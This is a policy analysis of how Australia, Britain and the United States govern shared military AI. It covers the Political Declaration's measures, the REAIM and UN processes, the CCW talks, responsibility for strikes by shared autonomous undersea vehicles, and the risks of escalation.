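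The standard TEVV methods ordered in NSPM-11 could spread to Australia and Britain even more easily. The NSA is central to writing them, and it has published joint advice on AI security with its Five Eyes partners. If the methods are demanding and the NSA shares them, British and Australian testers may adopt them without negotiation through AUKUS. The officials responsible had to submit the methods for review by 3 October 2026. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the allies may see the methods long before the public does.

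## The Political Declaration and other allied commitments

The United States can rewrite its testing rules without consulting Britain or Australia. But in the 2023 Political Declaration, all three countries publicly promised other governments that they would test their military AI rigorously and have senior officials oversee the riskiest systems. Since 2025 the Trump administration has stopped the joint work to implement these commitments and has voted against UN resolutions that its closest allies support.

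### The ten measures

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long and has no legal force. It lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that the endorsing governments think states should carry out, followed by six commitments to apply, publicise and discuss them. In a paper of the same title, Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each measure. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped develop the text, but Chris Jenks, an army legal adviser, had not. They stress that the declaration covers all military AI, from payroll software to weapons.

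Under measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use military AI lawfully. Steene and Jenks treat reviews as one option, alongside training in the law of armed conflict or a system for reporting violations. A government could therefore follow measure B without reviewing a particular weapon. Britain and Australia have a separate treaty duty to review new weapons, so the measure adds little for them.

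Measure A commits states to ensuring that their armed forces adopt the principles. Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks cite the senior approvals in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as an example. Unlike the directive, Measure C can include decision support, such as a program that recommends targets.

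Measure H of the Political Declaration calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and measure I for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses throughout the system's life. If a model keeps learning or is continually updated, states should ensure that its critical safety features have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring". Britain's rulebook, JSP 936, is stricter because it requires new tests after an update. Monitoring might reveal a fault only after crews had started using the new version.

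Under measure F, a country's own defence staff should be able to audit the data, methods and documents behind its AI. Steene and Jenks add that the measure gives outsiders no such right. So an Australian tester who receives an American model without its training data cannot use measure F to demand the data.

Under measure G, people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained to understand what it can and cannot do. This is partly to reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. Measure E calls for "appropriate care" by everyone involved, and measure D calls for steps to minimise unintended bias.

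Measure J calls for safeguards against failure. For example, armed forces should be able to notice and prevent effects that nobody intended, and to step in when a system misbehaves, perhaps by switching it off. An undersea vehicle out of radio contact cannot receive an order to stop, but it could satisfy the measure with a timer or a strict limit on where it may go.

### What the text leaves out

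The version of the Declaration that the State Department published in February 2023 was firmer in several places than the final November text. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the February points. States were to design their AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate, which the final text gives only as an example. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and talks on how to apply the principles to exports of military AI. The November text omits all three. The point about exports was the closest the Declaration came to the situation inside AUKUS, where one country's forces use another's software.

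American diplomats may have traded these points for signatures. By October 2023 the United States had announced no endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. The timing is consistent with a trade, but governments may simply have needed several months to decide.

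The Declaration has never banned any weapon, set a maximum error rate, or required a person to approve an attack. It has also never required states to tell their allies when a shared system fails.

The Declaration also has no means of verification. No inspector or secretariat checks whether governments do what they promised, and governments have no common form for reporting progress. The closest provision is a commitment to "release appropriate information" about implementation, and each government decides what is appropriate. The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility on the reasonable ground that testing should be more rigorous where a failure would do more damage. But it also leaves critics who think a government has tested too little without an agreed minimum to cite.

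### From launch to standstill

The United States launched the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). By late November, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Australia, Britain and Canada were among the early endorsers (South China Morning Post, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*).

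The number of endorsements reached 51 in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), and 54 that March. In October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy US defense secretary, put it at almost 60. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) lists New Zealand among the later endorsers. The process stopped a few months later, so the final total is probably close to Hicks's figure.

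The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, with 161 representatives from 60 countries, 14 of which came as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the principles into policy, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). The delegates set up three working groups. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes how they divided the work:

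- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training and documentation.
- Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias.

Australia and Britain led none of them.

Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, said after the meeting that the Declaration should be "not just a piece of paper". The groups were supposed to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a description of a UN side event, mentions expert exchanges and help for countries with less experience. But there is no clear public sign that any group produced a test method, a standard or a final report. Some results may be private, since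 officials had wanted governments to be able to talk behind closed doors.

The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but it stopped calling the meetings on which the Declaration depended.

### The split at the United Nations

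In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Australia, Britain and Canada were among its co-sponsors, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, voted against it, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi.

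American diplomats had already opposed the text in committee in October. In its explanation, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and warned of a global regime with "centralized control" over a critical technology and American forces. It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, as Just Security reports.

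The resolution did little more than arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States objected to what the talks might lead to, and its objection had some basis, since Just Security also thought they could pave the way for a formal UN working group. The United States then did not attend the talks in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants discussed ideas ranging from a ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge, but agreed on none. Russia's delegate opposed the ban in person, and an American delegate could have done the same.

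The United States also changed its vote on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. Neither Australia nor Britain voted against that resolution or abstained.

Britain and the United States differ on some military AI questions, but they still vote together when nuclear weapons are involved. According to the United Nations record, both opposed a 2025 resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

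### A Coruña and New Zealand's position

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, whose summits are attended by governments, companies and academics. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. The United States also endorsed the document from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, but China did not because it objected to language on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons.

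Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third REAIM summit's declaration, adopted in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed on the final day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Australia, Britain and Canada, still well below the 60 or more in Seoul. The new document contains no commitment on nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Omitting the subject that had troubled China in 2024 therefore did not regain China's endorsement.

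REAIM's 2026 text, *Pathways to Action*, is more practical than the Political Declaration. It invites governments to include test requirements in their procurement procedures and to link each system to the uses it has been tested for. It also recommends audit trails, with "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned", and precautions against data poisoning. Under the text, decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgment. It encourages governments to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments where national security allows.

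Australia and Britain have thus endorsed incident reporting. No public AUKUS document requires it, though it is one of the measures that would most help the partners. Australia and Britain could cite *Pathways to Action* if they proposed a shared reporting form, but the United States never agreed to that document and could object on those grounds.

New Zealand endorsed the Political Declaration but is not on Spain's list. In September 2025 it was the only Five Eyes country among the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate a new instrument on autonomous weapons. It also co-sponsored that year's UN resolution on the subject, so its absence from Spain's list does not mean that it wants weaker rules.

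| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Endorsed in 2023 | Endorsed in 2023 | Launched it | Endorsed in 2023 | Endorsed by October 2024 |
| Statement of readiness to negotiate on autonomous weapons, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | Voted against | Co-sponsor | Not a main co-sponsor |
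| REAIM document, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not on Spain's list |

Australia, Britain and Canada take the same position in every row. They want international commitments on military AI but have not joined the push for a treaty. New Zealand wants to go further, and the United States under Trump wants less than the other four.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November a conference of the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree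 to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International thought the governments had only postponed the problem.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement allows for a text with no legal force.

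Australia's and Britain's positions in the closing session are harder to establish. Neither joined the seven countries, including New Zealand, that had proposed starting negotiations. In 2023 both had sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons with the United States, Canada and three other countries. The articles mostly restated the requirements of existing law. The sponsors' general position, that existing law is enough if states apply it properly, predates both the Trump administration and the Political Declaration.

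The allies disagree about details. In the 2025 talks the United States, like Russia and China, insisted on restricting the work to "lethal" weapons, while most states wanted to drop the word. Britain and New Zealand argued that a weapon that selects a target has in effect identified it, so the definition need not also mention identification. If the definition required a weapon to identify, select and engage its targets, a government might claim that a torpedo was not covered because the crew had identified the enemy ships beforehand and the software only chose among them.

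American diplomats argued that human control and judgment are useful for complying with the law but are not themselves legally required. Austria and the International Committee of the Red Cross think the law already implicitly requires them. Australia and Britain have two years to decide how closely to align with the American position.

### Whether a commitment has changed anything

Australia provides the best evidence that these documents influence policy. Its 2026 policy on military AI cites the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits, and its call for "well-defined use cases" resembles measures H and I. The defence department published the policy after the United States had lost interest in both processes, so it probably did not cite them to please the United States.

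The resemblance is weaker evidence than the citation because Australian officials could have found the wording in several places. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles had already called for "explicit, well-defined uses", and NATO adopted similar principles the following year. It is also unclear what officials would have left out of the policy without the Declaration.

The Declaration's influence on Britain is doubtful, because the defence ministry adopted its own ethical principles before the Declaration existed. JSP 936 came after the Declaration, but it links those principles to NATO's.

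The United States had the least to change, because the Declaration largely restated American policy as an international text. Measure D, for example, comes from a Pentagon principle on bias. In 2023 the United States could endorse all ten measures without changing how it tested any weapon. The Declaration would have mattered more if it had stopped a later administration from loosening those policies, but there is no public sign that it slowed the 2025 cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office. It would also be hard to show that the cuts broke measure I, which does not specify who must do the testing or how much they must do.

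The rewritten Directive 3000.09 will be a clearer test. If it removed senior approval for autonomous weapons without a replacement, it would contradict measure C, which was modeled on the old directive.

There is no clear public case of any AUKUS government delaying, redesigning or abandoning a weapon because of the Declaration or a REAIM document. If evidence of such influence exists, it is probably in routine documents that are rarely public, such as a test plan that adds a week of trials and cites measure I. The Declaration may also have had more effect in countries that started with fewer rules of their own, which would make the AUKUS members poor cases for judging its effect.

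The thin support in A Coruña suggests that non-binding texts matter to governments. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal commitment. A government that expected to ignore the document would have had little reason to hesitate over its details. However, several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements at all.

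### Soft norms or a treaty

Horowitz and Kahn defend non-binding cooperation mainly on practical grounds. Armed forces are already adopting AI, some with few policies to guide them, and they now want to learn how to use it safely. Treaty talks move slowly and tend to focus on restrictions. If diplomats spend years negotiating rules without the people who build and use the systems, the rules may no longer fit the technology by the time they are agreed. Voluntary exchanges can start at once, and they can reduce the risk of accidents without asking any country to give up a weapon.

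Non-binding texts can also cover more kinds of military AI. The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, while the Political Declaration and *Pathways to Action* include software that only advises people. Much of the military AI now in use is of that kind, including the AUKUS submarine-detection software, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

Opponents argue that governments use non-binding norms to avoid binding ones. In 2023 an official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. On this view, a government can sign a list of good practices, tell its parliament and its critics that it has dealt with the problem, and then resist any binding rules.

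Some countries endorsed the Declaration without becoming less willing to support binding rules, which suggests that the effect critics describe was not the main one. Austria led one of the Declaration's working groups and New Zealand endorsed the text, yet both were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations in 2026. Australia, Britain and Canada fit the critics' account better, since they support soft commitments and have kept away from the treaty campaign. But they had joined the United States in proposing non-binding "principles and good practices" in March 2022, almost a year before the Declaration, so it cannot have changed their minds, though it may have made their position easier to defend.

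The critics' argument about durability is stronger. A change of government in Washington halted the Declaration's meetings without a vote or formal notice. A country can also leave a treaty, but it usually has to give the other members advance notice and an explanation. But the United States would probably have refused to join a strong treaty. Under the Declaration, the United States, which has the most advanced military AI, discussed test methods with dozens of other countries for almost two years, which no treaty proposal had achieved.

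Horowitz and Kahn's case would be much stronger if the working groups had produced something an Australian engineer could still use now that the meetings have stopped, such as a published method for retesting an updated model.

### Without Washington

An ally can keep stricter weapons rules than the United States for many years without losing the alliance, as Australia and Britain have done. Both joined the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, neither of which the United States has joined. Their forces have continued to operate alongside American ones, and the cluster munitions convention includes an article that permits such cooperation.

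Military AI is a harder case than cluster bombs because an Australian officer can recognise a cluster bomb and refuse to load it, but cannot tell by looking at a sonar model whether anyone retested it after its last update. Australia and Britain can follow every measure in the Declaration without American help for software that their own engineers develop. For American software, they depend on evidence from the US government, which no longer takes part in the process, and measure F gives them no right to see that evidence.

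At A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government would be better off if all of them showed restraint, but none wants to be the only one that does. This is only partly true of testing. A navy that tests its torpedoes thoroughly benefits whatever its rivals do, because it is less likely to discover in battle that they don't work. Australia and Britain therefore have their own good reasons to keep looking for such faults. The dilemma is more serious for precautions that mainly protect other people, such as extra trials to ensure that software does not mistake fishing boats for warships, because these take time and rarely help win battles. Governments are most likely to relax these precautions if nobody abroad asks about them.

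Australia and Britain could take over the Political Declaration's unfinished work on assurance with Canada, which co-led the accountability group, and publish what they agree. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over the Declaration's work of helping less experienced countries, but it is not clear that REAIM will last. RSIS noted that the 2026 summit ended without any word on whether there would be another, and suggested that any future summit concentrate on implementation instead of producing a fourth document.

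Australia and Britain would gain more influence through AUKUS contracts than through another summit. In the signature AUKUS project, joint work on undersea payloads, Britain could make part of any payment for American software conditional on the supplier handing over test results for each new version and reporting failures to all three navies. An American company might accept these terms to win the order, even though its government did not endorse the document that recommends them. American secrecy and export rules would still determine whether the company could send the results abroad.

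## Responsibility and escalation when allies share autonomous systems

In July 2025, operators in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine Excalibur, which was more than 10,000 miles away in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that this was the first time Britain and Australia had shown they could use uncrewed submarines this large interchangeably, "as a single fighting force". According to Janes, the operators belonged to the Royal Navy, so the chain of command was probably British even though the control room was in Australia.

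The test raised few legal problems, since Excalibur attacked nothing, but the Australian Department of Defence expects the three armed forces to "collectively employ each other's autonomous systems at great distances". During the same exercise, a battle staff drawn from all three navies directed seabed operations from a ship for the first time, according to GovCon Exec's *AUKUS Partners Advance Seabed Warfare Capabilities at Talisman Sabre 25*. Each country will also be able to buy the undersea payloads that the others develop, including some for strikes.

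### A hypothetical strike

Suppose that in 2029 the three allies are at war and a British UUV is guarding a strait. It carries an American torpedo, as Excalibur did in a test in September 2026. An Australian sailor supervises it from Australia. American engineers trained its recognition model, partly on Australian recordings. The UUV sinks a ship that the model classified as an enemy minelayer. The ship turns out to be a neutral survey vessel, and 20 people die.

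Britain should have reviewed the weapon's legality beforehand under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which covers any new weapon that a party develops, acquires or adopts. Australia is also a party, but in this example it neither built nor bought the vehicle. It is unclear whether a navy "adopts" a weapon when one of its sailors operates an ally's, though a cautious Australian lawyer would probably want a review anyway. The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. It reviews weapons under its own policies, and officials might not count a model supplied for a British vehicle as an American weapon. Each government could therefore plausibly think that another had checked the combination of vehicle, torpedo and software.

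The protocol also has detailed rules on attacks, including a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Most of these rules protect people and objects on land, so they matter less underwater. When one vessel attacks another, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians and otherwise defers to the law of naval warfare, whose customary rules also bind the United States. If the same UUV fired a missile at a port, the protocol's full rules would bind Britain and Australia, but only those that are also customary law would bind the United States.

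Several people might have authority to stop the attack. The Australian sailor could send an order to abort if the communications link worked, and the vehicle's British commander could tell the sailor to send one. But the two would be following different rules of engagement, which are a government's orders about when its military may use force. These rules are mostly secret and often stricter than the law. If Australia required a second sensor to confirm every target and Britain did not, the two navies would have to agree on which setting to load into the vehicle. If they changed the setting with each handover, the vehicle could be allowed to attack a ship that it had been barred from attacking a minute earlier.

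Allies already manage such differences when they lend each other personnel. On 4 March 2026 an American submarine with three Australian sailors aboard sank the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena off Sri Lanka. Australia was not taking part in military action against Iran. According to Navy Times' *Australian submariners have a brush with Iran war* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said long-standing arrangements ensure that Australians serving with foreign forces follow Australian law and policy. He also said none of them had taken part in offensive action. Jennifer Parker, a defence consultant, said it would have been simple for the sailors to keep away from the consoles or the control room.

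The rules are not public. Greene reports in *Richard Marles, Mark Hammond deny Australian sailors involved in US submarine strike* that the navy chief denied anyone had ordered the Australians to their bunks, but neither he nor the defence minister would describe what the sailors were doing during the attack, which killed at least 87 people.

This solution works for sailors because they can leave the room, but Australia could not remove its recordings from an American model already trained on them. There is no suggestion that Australian data helped to find the Dena. If it had, Albanese could still have said truthfully that no Australian sailor took part, but he would have found it harder to say that Australia had contributed nothing.

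### Who answers for it

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so Australia would be responsible for the hypothetical strike if the sailor was acting on Australian orders. If Australia had placed the sailor entirely under British command, responsibility would probably pass to Britain. If a joint staff gave the order, the survey ship's government could bring claims against both countries. In determining responsibility, the nationality of the people controlling Excalibur matters more than where they work.

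An honest mistake may not break the law if the attackers took reasonable precautions. The dispute would then be about whether the precautions were reasonable, and the test records would be important evidence. If nobody had tested the model on survey ships, or if the Americans knew it mistook them for minelayers and had not told their allies, the attackers would find it much harder to defend the attack.

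The United States supplied the model but did not carry out the strike. The relevant rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. As quoted by Nolte and Aust, it makes a state responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act if the state helps "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The help need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the act. The commission's commentary also requires the helper to intend that the act take place, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*.

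American engineers who thought their model was sound would not meet that test. They would come closer if they had kept supplying the model unchanged after three reports of the same error. The test therefore gives governments an incentive not to ask how their software performs abroad, since a government that knows less may be harder to hold responsible. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), written by a group of scholars, proposes a stricter test under which it is enough that the helper "should have known". That would make ignorance less useful, but the proposal is not binding.

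Article 16 also works poorly when allies have different duties. If a treaty bars Australia, but not the United States, from doing something, the United States commits no wrongful act by doing it, so Australia can help unless the treaty itself bans assistance.

Even a very close ally will sometimes withhold data when it expects the United States to use that data unlawfully. In 2025 Britain stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought the American strikes on them were illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to Bertrand's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (2025). Canada told the Americans not to use its information for the strikes. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that after some 20 strikes, and with more announced,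 no partner could claim not to know what its intelligence might be used for. The case for complicity would be much weaker after an unexpected software error.

### The cluster munitions precedent

The best precedent for allies with unequal duties is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States never joined. It bans the weapons and also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to use them. Before the text was final, Australia, Britain, Canada and other countries objected that the ban on assistance could make fighting alongside Americans unworkable. The negotiators responded with Article 21. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011) describes leaked cables showing that American diplomats also worked to influence the outcome on this point.

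Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in joint operations with countries that might use these weapons. Members still may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone choose the munitions. They must also encourage other countries to join the convention and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

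Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions disagree about how much they may help allies who use the weapons. By 2013 at least 36 countries, including New Zealand, thought the ban on assistance still applied during joint operations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Interpretative Issues and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2013). Australia reads Article 21 as an exception to the ban. When a parliamentary committee asked whether Australian personnel could help allies use the weapons during joint operations, a government lawyer replied "yes—it can", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Interoperability*. Australians may plan missions in a combined headquarters or provide logistics, but may not fire or release a cluster munition. The defence department said that in practice they should be neither first nor last in the chain of command when an ally uses one. Human Rights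 Watch and a Harvard law clinic objected that Australian troops could load and aim the gun as long as someone else pulled the trigger.

The convention clearly changed which weapons the stricter allies own and what their forces may do themselves. Britain gave up its cluster munitions and developed alternatives. It did not think the treaty obliged it to remove foreign stockpiles from its territory, but it sought their removal anyway, and they were gone by November 2010. In June 2025 a British minister told the House of Lords that British forces had since operated effectively with all their allies, including in combat (Parallel Parliament's *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025)). Governments have an interest in making such claims, but the alliance evidently survived.

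The effect on how allies help each other is weaker. According to Humanity & Inclusion, in 2023 and 2024 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions that reportedly passed through Germany, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

Australia and Britain could write a similar rule for autonomous weapons. It might let their forces serve alongside American weapons that select their own targets but forbid them to launch one or set its target list. Development would be harder to cover, because Article 21 protects members who fight beside a country with different rules but does not let them help develop the banned weapon, and joint development is the main purpose of Pillar II. The phrase "neither first nor last in the chain" would also be little help with software, since an Australian who labelled sonar recordings two years earlier is near the start of the chain for every attack the model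 later recommends.

### How a mistake underwater could spread

The survey ship was a wartime mistake. Many analysts worry more about a peacetime mistake that starts a war, and they think uncrewed undersea vehicles make one more likely, partly because communicating with them is difficult. Radio travels badly through seawater. Very low frequencies penetrate a few tens of metres but need antennas kilometres long (Furgolle 2026, *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*). A vehicle can raise a mast or release a buoy, but these suit small vehicles poorly and may reveal their position. Sound carries much further, but it bends on the way and travels at only about 1.5 kilometres a second. A message from a vehicle to an operator 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 20, even if both get through at the first attempt.

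An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) may have to interpret sounds on its own. Furgolle notes that software for recognising objects underwater lags behind similar software for land and air. A faint mechanical sound near a cable could come from a repair ship, a submarine, or another country's UUV, which has no crew to answer a radio call.

Gerald Mako argues in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that if one system misreads a signal and its reaction triggers a response from another, the situation can worsen before any person has time to intervene. For example, an Australian vehicle might turn towards a Chinese one to hear it better. The Chinese vehicle's software might classify the turn as preparation for an attack and switch on its active sonar. The Australian software might then classify the sonar as a sign that the Chinese vehicle was about to fire. Both machines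 would be following their instructions, even though neither government had decided to threaten the other.

It may be hard to establish who did what after an incident. Satellites and radar can track a surface ship, but an autonomous vehicle can damage a cable without being seen near it. Leo Miles, an independent analyst, argues in *Who Cut the Cable?*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that this weakens deterrence because states cannot reliably punish an attacker they cannot identify. Australia is particularly vulnerable because about 99% of its international data passes through 15 cables.

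Shared equipment would make attribution even harder. If China recovered pieces of a British vehicle armed with an American torpedo, it might reasonably hold both countries responsible, though neither had been in control. The three governments would have to agree on what had happened before they responded, and if that took four days, even an honest answer could look like a cover-up.

In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) considers how maritime law applies to uncrewed vehicles in hostile acts short of war. The rules are unclear in places, which makes it easier for one government to misjudge how another will respond. Baker does not claim that such incidents must escalate, since escalation also depends on domestic politics and relations between the countries.

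### No crew to lose

The main reply is that governments react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing people. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested this with national security professionals. All the groups played through the same crisis, in which someone shot down an American military aircraft, but some were told it was a drone and others that it had a crew. Groups were assigned to the two versions at random, so differences in their responses probably came from whether the aircraft had a crew. Lin-Greenberg reported in War on the Rocks that the drone games led to less escalation, and a survey experiment supported the result.

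This is good evidence about the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft, but weaker evidence about the loss of UUVs, which may be out of contact and whose owners may not know for days why they disappeared. The players were also responding to the loss of their own drone. A country whose ship is sunk by a drone has lost people, and may take little comfort in the fact that the drone had no crew.

Real incidents are consistent with the wargame's results but add little evidence. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, and President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) attributes his restraint to the drone being uncrewed, though a single case cannot rule out other reasons. In 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it after the United States protested. In both cases a person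 decided to take or destroy the machine, so neither is much evidence about software that attacks by mistake.

Lin-Greenberg also describes an opposing effect. Governments use drones more readily because they put no crew at risk, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. To take invented figures, suppose crewed patrols lead to four incidents a year, each with a 5% chance of becoming a serious crisis, and uncrewed patrols lead to 30, each with a 1% chance. Uncrewed patrols would then cause an average of 0.3 crises a year, compared with 0.2 for crewed ones, even though each incident was one-fifth as likely to become a crisis. Nobody seems to have good figures for undersea vehicles.

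### Slow vehicles and fixed limits

Undersea vehicles are also slow, despite talk of "machine speed". *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) lists the speed of Australia's Ghost Shark as about 13 kilometres an hour and that of the American Orca as 15. A Ghost Shark would need more than two hours to reach a contact 30 kilometres away, which is often enough time to raise a mast and ask for instructions. The danger is greater at close range and with armed vehicles, since a torpedo is several times faster than the vehicle that launches it. China also claims a speed of 37 kilometres an hour for its largest designs, which would leave less time to consult.

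A submarine captain who hears a torpedo coming may fire back to save everyone aboard. A UUV has no crew to protect, so navies could forbid it to fire in its own defence and accept that they will sometimes lose one. In peacetime, this would remove one of the most likely ways for a misunderstanding to turn into an exchange of fire. Navies would have to pay to replace lost vehicles, and an enemy could capture one that did not fight back and perhaps learn secrets from it.

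Navies can also restrict where a vehicle goes and what it does. An unarmed survey UUV cannot attack anything if its software misreads a sound, though it could still collide with something or alarm someone. An armed one could stay inside a small area closed to civilian ships and shut down after 24 hours. But a geographic limit depends on the vehicle knowing where it is, and satellite navigation does not work underwater. If a vehicle's estimated position drifts by one kilometre a day, after a week it could be seven kilometres outside its permitted area and still record that it had obeyed every instruction. Testers would need to check the navigation as carefully as the recognition software.

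Uncertainty about where undersea systems are or what they carry can also "impose caution on competitors", as Horowitz notes. But he also lists plausible deniability among the attractions of UUVs, and a government that expects to escape blame may take more risks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the two sides already think war is close.

Together, the replies considerably weaken the case against unarmed vehicles. They do less to weaken the case against armed vehicles that can choose targets while out of contact, which are also the hardest to restrain from a control centre on the other side of the world.

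### Mako's proposals and the missing public rule

In June 2026 Mako proposed that Australia work with Britain and the United States on protocols for managing escalation. The protocols would set common procedures for keeping vehicles out of one another's way, specify when a system may operate without direct human oversight, and give the governments a rapid channel for communicating after an incident. Mako wants the partners to build these measures into the signature project from the start. That is sensible, because a vehicle without a reliable way to stop may be expensive to redesign after three navies have bought it. The channel would help the allies give the same account of a damaged vehicle, but they would also need a channel to Beijing to calm a crisis with China.

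Mako's second proposal is an Australian military doctrine that identifies when a person must intervene. An independent body within the armed forces would assess high-risk systems before they entered service. Tests would include poor communications, enemy interference and ambiguous contacts, the conditions in which human control is expected to fail, according to the escalation argument. Australia's current policy lets the official in charge choose how much control is appropriate, so this doctrine would be a real change.

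The third proposal is for Australia to promote regional norms on notification and de-escalation, perhaps through the meetings that Southeast Asian defence ministers hold with partners including China and the United States. Governments could also report incidents involving autonomous vessels without disclosing how the vessels work. Navies have reason to resist, because a report reveals where a secret vehicle was. They might start by reporting collisions and vehicles that drift ashore, which outsiders are likely to discover anyway.

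There is no clear public sign that AUKUS has adopted a rule on who must review a shared autonomous weapon, who may stop it, or who is responsible for a wrongful strike. The Australian Department of Defence promises only that the partners will develop and deliver their technologies in line with their "respective international legal obligations and commitments". Each country therefore keeps its own duties, and the department does not explain what happens when these conflict during an operation. Unpublished rules may exist, as they do for Australians on American submarines.

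A sailor in Australia could follow secret rules on when to send an abort order, but those rules would not reassure a neutral government whose ship had just sunk. The partners could publish at least one rule without helping an enemy. Under that rule, the country whose officer last controlled the vehicle would answer the first claim, and the three countries would divide the cost among themselves later.
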